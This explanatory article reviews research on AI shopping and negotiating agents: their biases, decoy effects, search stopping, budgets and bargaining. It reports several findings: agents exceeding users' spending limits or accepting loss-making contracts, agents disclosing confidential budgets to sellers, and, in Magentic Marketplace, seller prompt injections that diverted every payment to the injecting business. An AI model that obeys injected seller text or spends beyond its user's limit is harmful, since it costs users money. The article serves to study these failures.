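*Size of each effect in gpt-oss-120B, in percentage points, from Bose. No personality was assigned. The human figures are approximate.*

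The other two effects are conformity and framing. In the conformity test, based on Solomon Asch's experiments, several scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer before the model replies. In the framing effect, people prefer a safe option when a prompt describes outcomes as gains and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. Gpt-oss-120B showed neither effect until the prompt named the experiment, and then exceeded the human level in all four cases, though only slightly in one of them. A researcher who had run only the named version would have concluded that the model shared these human biases.

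The sunk-cost result didn't depend on naming or on the textbook scenario, so the model probably wasn't just recognizing the problem. But the test was easy, because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning was more cost-effective. A model that always abandons the project would also show no effect. A closer decision, like the one between the two hotel rooms, would be more informative. The model may also have learned the general advice to ignore sunk costs, which many books teach, but users would still want an agent that applies it.

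Other evidence is partly consistent with this. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that division had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average if the model had made the earlier investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. By contrast, people in the original experiment invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

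The result changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of trials as equal partners, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In another test, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, and gave it 69% of the money on average. This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because the executive also held stock options tied to the division and so stood to gain from its future success.

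*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, but Bose cites a 2026 study of eight models that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects. A developer can't assume that every model ignores money already spent, especially when several agents make a purchase together.

### A phone that nobody should buy

A decoy is an option that a seller adds to make another option look better. In the example below, the first two phones come from a 2023 experiment and the third is added for illustration.

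| Phone | Price | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $130 | 40 |
| B | $350 | 60 |
| C (decoy) | $440 | 55 |

Phone B is cheaper and better than phone C. Phone A is cheaper than C but has a lower rating, so it doesn't clearly beat C. Psychologists call this asymmetric dominance because only one of the original options dominates the decoy.

If a buyer with a utility function picks A over B, adding option C can't make them switch to B, because that would mean ranking B above A. The corresponding principle for noisy buyers, called regularity, is that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Huber and colleagues showed in 1982 that people violate regularity. Adding a decoy typically shifts human choices by 20–30%, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026).

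An added option can also make an existing one more popular without being inferior to it. In an example from Tversky and Simonson, described in *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019), people chose equally often between a cheap, basic camera and a medium one. Adding an expensive, high-quality camera made the medium one more popular because it now looked like a compromise. Similarly, sales of Williams-Sonoma's existing bread maker rose after the retailer introduced a larger, more expensive model.

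*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the decoy effect in language models, using frying pans, phones, cars and homes as the products. It measured how much more often a model chose the product the decoy was meant to favour when the decoy was present.

| Model | Decoy favours the more expensive product | Decoy favours the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | −15 | −17 |
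| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | −2 | +8 |
| Mistral 7B | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +24 | −3 |
| Flan-T5 | −18 | +20 |
| GPT-4 | +38 | +5 |

*Change in the favoured product's share, in percentage points, from Itzhak and colleagues. GPT-4 first saw an unrelated example choice, because it sometimes refused to choose without one. Its +5 is not significantly different from zero.*

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions tends to introduce or strengthen human biases. The decoy scores only partly support this, because a model that picks at random scores −17 rather than zero. It chooses the favoured product half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. GPT-3 scored close to −17 because it nearly always chose the last option listed. GPT-3.5's higher scores may therefore mostly show that its choices depended on the products.

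GPT-4's 38 points are much harder to dismiss, since noise can only lower the score. Flan-T5's −18 came from a cruder mistake. It nearly always bought the more expensive of two products, and when an even more expensive decoy was added, it sometimes bought the decoy instead.

All of these models are long out of date, but researchers who model markets still have to make assumptions about decoys. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites the 2023 result and treats decoys as a way for sellers to exploit AI shoppers. By contrast, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that an agent always picks the product with the highest true utility for its user, whatever else is on offer.

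Recent experiments don't settle which assumption is better. In the Apple Watch experiment, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash failed a test that requires regularity, but the test also depends on other conditions, so failing it doesn't show that decoys worked. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added options to text-classification tasks for a decision model called Jev. On bank customers' messages, adding an unrelated or similar option changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed it in 15%. The paraphrase result doesn't necessarily violate regularity, because two near-identical options can split the support that one used to have, and another option can then become the top choice without gaining support.

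Researchers could easily test for a decoy effect directly on a mock shop such as ACES. They would add a listing that is worse in every respect than one product but not than its rival, and shuffle the listings' positions to separate the decoy's effect from the layout's.

### Risk, losses and waiting

A buyer who fears losses may also pay too much for extended warranties, and an impatient one may choose a cheap refrigerator that costs more to run. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, measured these tendencies in nine models by fitting the formulas that economists use for people. In these formulas, winning $g$ dollars is worth $g^{\alpha}$, and losing $l$ dollars is worth $-\lambda\,l^{\beta}$.

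The parameter $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. If $\lambda$ is 2 and both exponents are 1, a coin toss in which the buyer wins $15 or loses $10 has a value of (15 − 20)/2 = −2.5, so the buyer refuses it even though it gains $2.50 on average. If the exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, the buyer avoids risk when choosing between gains.

Ross and colleagues first checked whether the models could play the games. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered questions about gambles consistently enough. Only those two and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed the test for choices between money now and later. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two Llama 2 models failed this second test because they preferred $0 now to some positive sums later.

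Ross and colleagues called the overall pattern in their results "neither entirely human-like nor entirely economicus-like". Both GPT-4 models were less averse to losses than people. They were also less averse to risk when choosing between gains, although Ross and colleagues describe their risk aversion as similar to people's in the paper's introduction. GPT-4 avoided risk when choosing between losses, where people tend to seek it. All three models that passed the time test were more impatient than people.

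These findings don't hold for later models. In the experiments by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion and mostly chose whichever option paid more on average. But it demanded less compensation for longer waits, which is inconsistent with preferring money sooner. Qwen3-8B, from the same family, demanded more for longer waits, as people do.

### Neither human-like nor rational

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) looked for a general rule in *Behavioral Economics of AI* by putting classic psychology questions to older models from four developers. Larger or newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. On preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six questions and Claude 2 to one. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions rationally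 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally.

This rule would be useful if it held, because price and quality are matters of preference. But it is based on 16 questions, many of them famous, and Bose's results show that a model can easily reproduce a published human result when prompted.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of 100 types of invented product. An added sentence suggested either pleasure or practical need. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the sentence suggested pleasure, and people shift in the same direction.

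Some of this behavior is good service, since a user who calls a purchase a treat probably wants something nicer. The payment method is harder to justify as a reason to choose the premium version. The models chose that version 36% more often when the user was paying with a gift card than from a checking account, although the user could keep any unspent balance in both cases.

The models made choices similar to people's, but mostly didn't trade off price and quality as people do. In people, thoughts of pleasure reduce attention to price and increase attention to quality. Among the ten models for which Sun and colleagues could measure this, only 26% of combinations of model and sentence type showed both changes. A seller who used research on people to predict how such an agent would respond to a price cut could therefore be wrong.

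Gpt-oss-120B also departed from both patterns when Bose gave it an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. People's estimates typically move about halfway towards such a number. The model ignored the number when it knew the answer and almost copied it when asked about an invented quantity. Copying may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information, but an agent shopping for an unfamiliar product might likewise take a seller's crossed-out "original price" as its estimate of the product's value.

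"Human-like" and "rational" can therefore describe a model's answers to a particular kind of question, asked in a particular way, but they are poor descriptions of the model as a whole.

Results from small open models are a poor guide to how the larger models that many buying agents use will behave. The reversed endowment effect comes mostly from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models of different sizes gave different results on waiting. Size also doesn't change behaviour in a consistent direction. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the added sentences affected Gemma 3 27B about three times as much as Gemma 3 4B, while the two larger Qwen3 models responded less than the two smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the effect in the Qwen3 models and increased it in two of them.

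Open models are still useful for developing the tests because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect how they work. A company can then ask its own agent the same two questions to find out whether the agent would sell a mug for less than it would pay for one.

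## Searching before buying: Magentic Marketplace and Tool-Lab

In ACES and PriceBench, the agent saw every option at once, along with everything it could learn about each one. An agent that has to search for products must decide which listings to open, which sellers to ask and when to stop. It can weigh price against quality perfectly and still buy a worse product because it never looked at the best one. GARP and the logit model don't detect this failure, because they only test how a buyer chooses among options it knows about.

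### When to stop looking

In 1979, Martin Weitzman published what is now economists' standard rule for when to stop searching. A buyer should inspect another offer as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost of inspecting it.

Suppose a user wants a particular coffee machine. Many shops sell it, at prices anywhere between €100 and €200, all equally likely, and checking a shop's price costs €2 in fees and waiting time. If the best price so far is $b$, the chance that the next shop is cheaper is $(b-100)/100$, and a cheaper shop saves half the distance from $b$ to €100 on average. The expected saving from one more check is therefore

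$$\frac{(b-100)^2}{200}.$$

If the best price so far is €150, another check saves €12.50 on average, which is more than its €2 cost, so the agent should keep looking. At €110 it saves only €0.50, so the agent should buy. The saving equals the cost at €120, so the agent should take the first price at or below that.

| Cost of checking one shop | Buy at or below | Shops checked, on average | Price paid, on average | Average loss from taking the first price instead |
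|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.02 | €102 | 50 | €101 | €48 |
| €2 | €120 | 5 | €110 | €32 |
| €10 | €145 | 2.2 | €122 | €15 |
| €50 | €200 | 1 | €150 | €0 |

*Optimal search in the coffee-machine example. The loss takes the cost of checking into account.*

We can't judge how well an agent searched from the number of offers it looked at unless we also know the cost of looking. Buying from the first shop is an expensive mistake if checking another shop costs two cents, but the right decision if it costs €50. If looking is free, the agent should look at every offer that might be better.

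When offers differ in advance, the agent also has to choose an order. Weitzman gave each unopened offer a reservation value $z$, which solves

$$E[\max(X-z,\,0)]=c,$$

where $X$ is what the offer turns out to be worth and $c$ is the cost of inspecting it. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) describes $z$ as the amount that would make the buyer indifferent between stopping and opening the offer. The best policy is to open offers from the highest reservation value down and stop when the best one found beats every reservation value that remains, as *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) explains.

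Ranking shops by reservation value can put an unlikely discount first. Suppose one shop is certain to give €20 off, another has a one-in-five chance of giving €60 off and otherwise gives nothing, and visiting either costs €2. The reservation values are €18 for the certain discount and €50 for the uncertain one, so the agent should try the uncertain one first, although its average discount is only €12. If the agent doesn't get the €60 discount, it can still take the €20 one. After visiting costs, this order gains €24.40 on average, compared with €24.00 for the reverse order.

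The rule assumes that the buyer knows how prices vary. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) points out that without this knowledge, no single stopping rule can stay within a fixed distance of the optimum for every distribution. A buying agent that doesn't know what coffee machines cost can't tell whether €120 is a good price.

### A market with agents on both sides

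In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, nearly all at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents had to find out for themselves what was on offer. Each customer and each business has its own agent. A customer's agent can search for businesses, message them, and pay for an order they propose. A business's agent answers questions and proposes orders. The search results contain only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent may have to ask about prices and amenities.

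There were two invented markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for building contractors, each in a version with 33 customers and 99 businesses and a version with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes everything. The customer's utility is

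$$U=V\times F-P,$$

where $P$ is the price, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, $V$ is $22. Paying $9 at a restaurant with both amenities yields a utility of $13, while paying $8 at one without live music yields −$8, which is worse than buying nothing.

Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. The researchers compare it with the optimum, where every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets the whole request. Because the request defines what counts as a good purchase, the agent's default preferences shouldn't matter, and any shortfall from the optimum is a loss to the customer.

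Bansal and colleagues also calculated what three simple rules would achieve:

- picking at random among businesses that sell the right items
- picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking amenities
- picking at random among businesses that meet the whole request, without checking prices

When the agents wrote their own search queries and got pages of ten results, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all beat the first two rules. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum and also beat the third rule. These two models could therefore ask the right questions and compare the answers, but they did less well when they had to find the businesses themselves.

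The small open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also did well when given the three best matches, but much worse when they ran their own searches. GPT-OSS-20B still beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both conditions. Qwen3-14B did badly throughout. It often stopped before paying, or bought repeatedly without comparing offers.

### More search results, worse purchases

In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. These results are the agent's consideration set, the options it can choose from. Welfare fell for the models tested as the list grew, although a longer list can't reduce the expected gain for a buyer that follows Weitzman's rule, because that buyer can ignore the additions. In the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, the least affected model, by 44% for GPT-5 and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5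 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may be a poor guide to how it performs at normal settings.

Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business on the list, but this didn't improve its purchases. Bansal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 is good at guessing which businesses to contact, while the extra results confuse GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Contacting unsuitable businesses also fills the agent's context with irrelevant messages and makes it more likely that a poor proposal arrives first.

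The researchers call the result a paradox of choice, a term for people choosing worse, or not at all, when they have many options. The term fits only loosely, because nearly all of the 100 results were useless to the customer. The simulation includes only three businesses built around each customer's order, and the researchers made sure that an order tailored to one customer would not satisfy another. The experiment shows that some models are bad at picking out a few suitable sellers from many unsuitable ones, but it doesn't test whether they would struggle to choose among 100 good restaurants.

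A longer search also exposes the agent to more text written by sellers. In a separate test, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others tried prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model in text that it reads as data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the business that used it.

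### The first proposal wins

The agents' strongest habit was to accept the first proposal they received. Across models and markets, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

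GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored whichever business sent a proposal first. This bias differs from a position effect in a list, because the same models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often when only their order in the search results changed.

Under the stopping rule, accepting the first proposal without waiting is a mistake in this market. The utility formula subtracts nothing for messages or delay, so even a small chance of a cheaper proposal makes waiting worthwhile. An agent on a real platform would have some reason to stop sooner, since each message uses computing time and a hungry customer may not want to wait for three restaurants to reply.

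The researchers describe the result as an advantage for "response speed over quality", which goes further than their test supports, because they don't report making the later proposals better than the first. If the proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one, though the agent couldn't have known that in advance. To measure how much quality an agent gives up for speed, researchers could lower the second proposal's price in steps and find the discount at which the agent starts to wait for it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measured the value of sales lines in much the same way.

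The welfare results also suggest that some agents compare offers. When they had the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a buyer who ignored prices, which would be hard if they paid the first suitable business to answer. They may have asked several businesses for prices in ordinary messages and then requested a formal proposal from the cheapest. If so, the first proposal would sometimes come after the agent had already compared prices.

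If agents do favor fast replies over good offers, businesses will gain more by speeding up their replies than by improving what they sell. But the simulated businesses couldn't learn from past sales, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would discover this. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect could be quite different in the agents people use now.

### Paying to see the weight of a bag of coffee

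In Tool-Lab, an agent has to request each piece of product information separately, so the researchers could see which facts a model requested as well as what it chose. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University released the study in September 2026 and revised it in October. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the main test, in which eight models chose between coffee products.

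The researchers gave agents either a specific instruction, which asked for the lowest price per weight, or a vaguer one. Requests for information were either free or carried a simulated charge of $10 each.

| Instruction | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

*Share of sessions in which the model chose the coffee with the lowest unit price, averaged over eight models, from Nordqvist's account.*

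The charge lowered the share by 60 percentage points under the vague instruction but by only 11 under the specific one. Under the vague instruction, models that faced the charge often didn't request the package weight, which they needed to calculate a unit price. They also skipped the cents, which Tool-Lab listed separately from the dollars. Few shops would split a price this way, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field. Models still sometimes didn't request the weight.

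The 29% may be the most sensible result in the table, even though it looks like the worst. Suppose one bag of coffee costs $9.50 for 250 grams and another costs $12 for 400 grams. The agent knows the prices but not the weights, and without the weights it would buy the lower-priced bag. The larger bag costs 3.0 cents a gram instead of 3.8, which saves $3.20 per bag. Learning both weights costs $20, so the user saves money overall only by buying at least seven of the larger bags. For a user who wants one bag, paying for the information would waste more money than the coffee costs.

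Whether the models that paid made a mistake depends on whether the $10 counts as a cost to the user. If the user has to pay it, the 83% that found the lowest unit price under the specific instruction mostly spent too much. If the user cares only about price per weight, which is the literal reading of the instruction, they were right to pay. To settle this, the experiment would have to subtract the inspection charges from what the user gained, as well as compare unit prices.

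The results with free inspection are easier to judge. A model told to find the lowest price per weight has no good reason to miss it when inspection is free, so the 6% failure rate reflects real mistakes. Under the vague instruction, missing the lowest price isn't necessarily a mistake even when inspection is free, because the user might prefer a smaller bag or better coffee.

With only two cost levels, the experiment also can't show how the models decided to stop. A model would inspect less at $10 if it compared the charge with the likely saving, but also if it simply avoided any charge. Testing charges of one cent, ten cents, one dollar and ten dollars would help distinguish the two, because the first kind of model would keep inspecting until the charge exceeded the likely saving, while the second would stop at one cent. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4 behaved more like the second kind, hardly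 ever using an expensive research tool that it needed and could afford.

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma also compared their models with field data on human consumers and found that the models searched more extensively. Like people, the models were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the drop was smaller. The stopping rule predicts this if inspecting a listing takes an agent less time and effort than it takes a person, but the models may still search too little.

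### Seeing every term and still choosing wrong

An agent that misses the best unit price may have failed to check the weight or failed to do the division. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) ruled out the first kind of failure by giving an 8-billion-parameter model all the terms of two subscription contracts and the value of each service. The model could buy either one or neither.

The contracts were awkward to compare. Over $T$ months at monthly usage $u$, a contract costs

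$$P=s+T\big[b+m+r\max(u-f,0)-d\,\mathbf{1}\{u\ge\tau\}\big],$$

where $s$ is a setup fee, $b$ the monthly charge, $m$ the seller's markup, $r$ the rate for usage above a free allowance $f$, and $d$ a monthly credit for customers whose usage reaches $\tau$. For example, a year's contract with a €15 setup fee, a €20 monthly charge including markup, €10 of extra usage a month and a €5 monthly credit costs €315. A plain contract at €25 a month costs only €300, although its monthly charge is higher.

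| Help or reasoning limit | Best option chosen | Average surplus | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 30.0% | −21.58 | 399 |
| 1,024 tokens | 50.2% | −2.04 | 1,226 |
| 8,192 tokens | 86.9% | 26.38 | 3,801 |
| Calculator, 256 tokens | 82.4% | 24.76 | 464 |
| Correct totals supplied, 256 tokens | 61.4% | 15.32 | 412 |

*Results on 12 scenarios from Ning. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, with those it reads counted at a tenth. Surplus is the value of the service minus its price, in simulated money, before the cost of tokens.*

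With the smallest reasoning limit, the model did no better than picking at random from its three options, partly because the limit cut off many answers and Ning counted an invalid answer as buying nothing. Even when the model received the correct totals and only had to subtract each one from the value of the service, it missed the best option in 38.6% of cases. Shops that publish clear total prices therefore can't assume that every agent will use them correctly.

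The stopping rule applies to reasoning as well as searching. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens used about 2,575 more tokens per decision. At Ning's assumed price of 0.001 a token, the extra tokens cost 2.6 units and raised the surplus by 28.4, so stopping at 1,024 tokens was a mistake. After token costs, the calculator produced a slightly higher surplus than the longest reasoning, 24.3 against 22.6.

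### When information has a price

Buying agents could face real charges for searching. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) describes a market in which they pay small sums for verified facts about products. An existing protocol, x402, already lets a website charge a fraction of a cent for a piece of data and lets an agent pay immediately. The paper is a proposal, not an experiment, and its prices are only illustrative.

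In the main example, an agent looks for a used car under £9,000. It pays £0.25 for a summary of the service history, £1.50 for a fuller record and a small fee to check whether an insurer has written the car off. It puts down £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks good. For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, the agent spends a few pence at most, mainly to confirm that the part fits. In both cases, it buys the most useful fact for the money and stops when the next fact is worth less than its price.

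Asking the user a question takes up their attention, and Ventirozos and Shardlow count that against asking in the same calculation. One question about how much coffee the user drinks might be worth more than several paid inspections. But an agent that avoids every charge would save a few pounds on the car search and might buy a car that an insurer had already written off.

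## Bargaining under a spending limit

In most of the experiments so far, an agent could accept a price or look elsewhere, but it couldn't negotiate. When an agent can bargain, a spending limit only partly describes what the user wants, since a user who allows "up to €200" usually hopes to pay much less. The agent might exceed the limit, which anyone can check by comparing the price with the instruction. It might also stay within the limit but pay more than it had to, which is harder to detect because only the seller knows the lowest price it would have accepted.

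Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested for both failures in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises for general readers. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba acted as buyers and sellers of real consumer products. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price and had instructions never to sell below it. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest price it could without exceeding its budget "under any circumstances". Its budget was set at one of five levels, from 0.8 times the wholesale price to 1.2 times the retail price. The two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

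### A budget too small for any deal

One car in the dataset, a Toyota Camry, has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596, so its buyer's budget could be anywhere from $17,277 to $32,394. No model exceeded a budget set at the retail price or at the top of that range, which is 20% above retail. These results don't show that the agents respect limits, because such generous limits hardly constrain them.

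A budget of $17,277 is a much sharper test because the seller can't go below $21,596. No price suits both sides, so the buyer's agent should walk away. Any deal would break at least one side's instructions, and a deal between the two limits, such as $20,000, would break both.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
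| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

*Share of all negotiations, from Zhu and colleagues.*

These averages include the two generous budgets, which no buyer exceeded. If each budget had the same number of negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the other three almost 20% of the time. The overspending can be large. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent paid $900 for an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, although the user wanted to spend $500.

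The small differences near the top of the table may not be meaningful. One language model classified whether the buyer had accepted and another extracted the price, so some apparent breaches could be misreadings. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

In the EconEvals procurement task, an agent that proposed a plan over its budget was told that the plan wasn't allowed. A payment service can similarly refuse any charge above a real user's limit. That would protect the user's money, though the agent could still agree to a deal it couldn't pay for.

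### Limits the agent has to calculate

A payment service can't enforce a limit that nobody has written down as a number, such as "don't buy this if it will lose us money". Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested a limit of this kind on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A shop's agent negotiated with a supplier's agent over how many units $q$ to order and what total $T$ to pay. The shop resells each unit for $60 and the supplier makes it for $30, so their expected profits are

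$$\pi_B = 60\,E[\min(D,q)]-T \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_S = T-30q ,$$

where $D$ is the number of units that customers want. Demand averages either 80 or 40, and only the shop's agent knows which. Both agents had instructions to reject any contract that would give them a negative profit.

Suppose a shop can buy 60 units for $2,500, and demand averages 40 units. The shop should refuse, because it can expect to sell at most 40 units on average, for $2,400, even though all 60 would sell for $3,600.

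In 2,160 negotiations between two copies of the same model, the most capable model from each developer never accepted a losing contract. Middle-tier models accepted one in 0.6% of negotiations and lowest-tier models in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini accepted them most often, in 36.2% of its negotiations, and the buyer nearly always took the loss.

The same model broke the fewest budgets in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The two tasks differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the different results is that Zhu's buyers only had to compare the price with a given number, while the buyers here had to calculate their limit. In 79% of the losing contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. In Ning's subscription experiment, a small model made similar mistakes when it had to compare total costs. Liang and Xu note that the failures were concentrated in the two models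 without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Since those were also the oldest models, the experiment can't show that the lack of reasoning caused the failures.

### Paying too much within the limit

Zhu and colleagues counted a purchase as overpayment if the buyer paid more than the retail price when its budget would have covered a lower price. With the largest budgets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen2.5 models overpaid at least occasionally. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did.

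This standard is lenient, since a buyer who pays $26,900 for the Camry passes even if the seller would have taken $21,600. The size of the discount is more informative. The average discount off the retail price varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets, and discounts shrank as budgets grew. Part of this is unavoidable, because a buyer with little money needs a big discount to buy at all. But once the budget covers the retail price, more money gives a buyer no reason to bargain less. Many agents nevertheless accepted the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget, as if the user would be happy to pay the maximum.

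Some buyer agents also revealed their budget when the seller asked, and the seller then quoted a price close to that figure, sometimes above the list price. Zhu and colleagues write that they had told buyers not to disclose the budget unless strictly necessary, but the system prompt they print contains only a general instruction not to reveal "internal thoughts or strategy". Clearer wording might have reduced these disclosures.

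In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), firm wording did help, but only when the user gave a number. An agent shopped for headphones with either a strictly confidential budget or a description of the customer that mentioned no amount, such as a consultant who travels often and wants strong noise cancellation. Another language model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay, which the researchers had set at between $50 and $500. When the true maximum was $100 higher, the estimate was $21 higher with a confidential budget and $100 higher with a description.

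Deleting the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation hardly changed this, because the agent's questions still revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for. Users who describe themselves to get better recommendations may therefore help a seller set a higher price. However, the experiment measured guesses rather than prices, and the researchers decided what each described customer would pay. It shows that language models agree on what a type of customer, such as a travelling consultant, would spend. A consultant who is thriftier than that might get a quote based on the wrong assumption.

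### Better agents, better prices

A user can also overpay because the seller has a better negotiator. Zhu and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen2.5 models paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. When those three were the sellers and DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, they received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 would have. Stanford HAI describes this as a loss of profit, but the percentages refer to the sale price, so the loss of profit could be far greater. For example, selling a Camry for 14% below its list price would cut the seller's margin by about 70%. The comparison covers only 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, so a few very expensive items must dominate it.

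Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied the same question with goods that people actually owned. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees volunteered to let Claude trade for them, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees then met to exchange the items.

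That market was one of four run in parallel with the same participants, and the only one whose deals Anthropic carried out. In two markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew which model they had. Without random assignment, the better model might have represented people with more attractive things to sell.

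| Outcome | Effect of having Opus 4.5 instead of Haiku 4.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

*Estimates from Anthropic. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.*

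The average item sold for $20.05, so the better agent was worth about 12% of the price to a buyer and 13% to a seller. Some gaps were much wider. The same broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that its estimates of the price effect may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trading partners.

The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's purchases and sales and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Still, the participants could compare all four sets of results, which a real customer could never do.

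The market was also unusually friendly. The volunteers were Anthropic employees who spent the company's money and traded with colleagues, some of whom asked their agents to be nice, and no business was trying to exploit anyone. Every agent was a Claude model, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it charges more for the better model. The pilot shows that people can fail to notice a gap between agents, but the size of the gap could be quite different in an ordinary shop.

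One agent also bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase didn't exceed any limit, and the price may have been good, but a second one is worth little to most people. The interviews lasted less than 10 minutes and evidently didn't cover everything the users owned.

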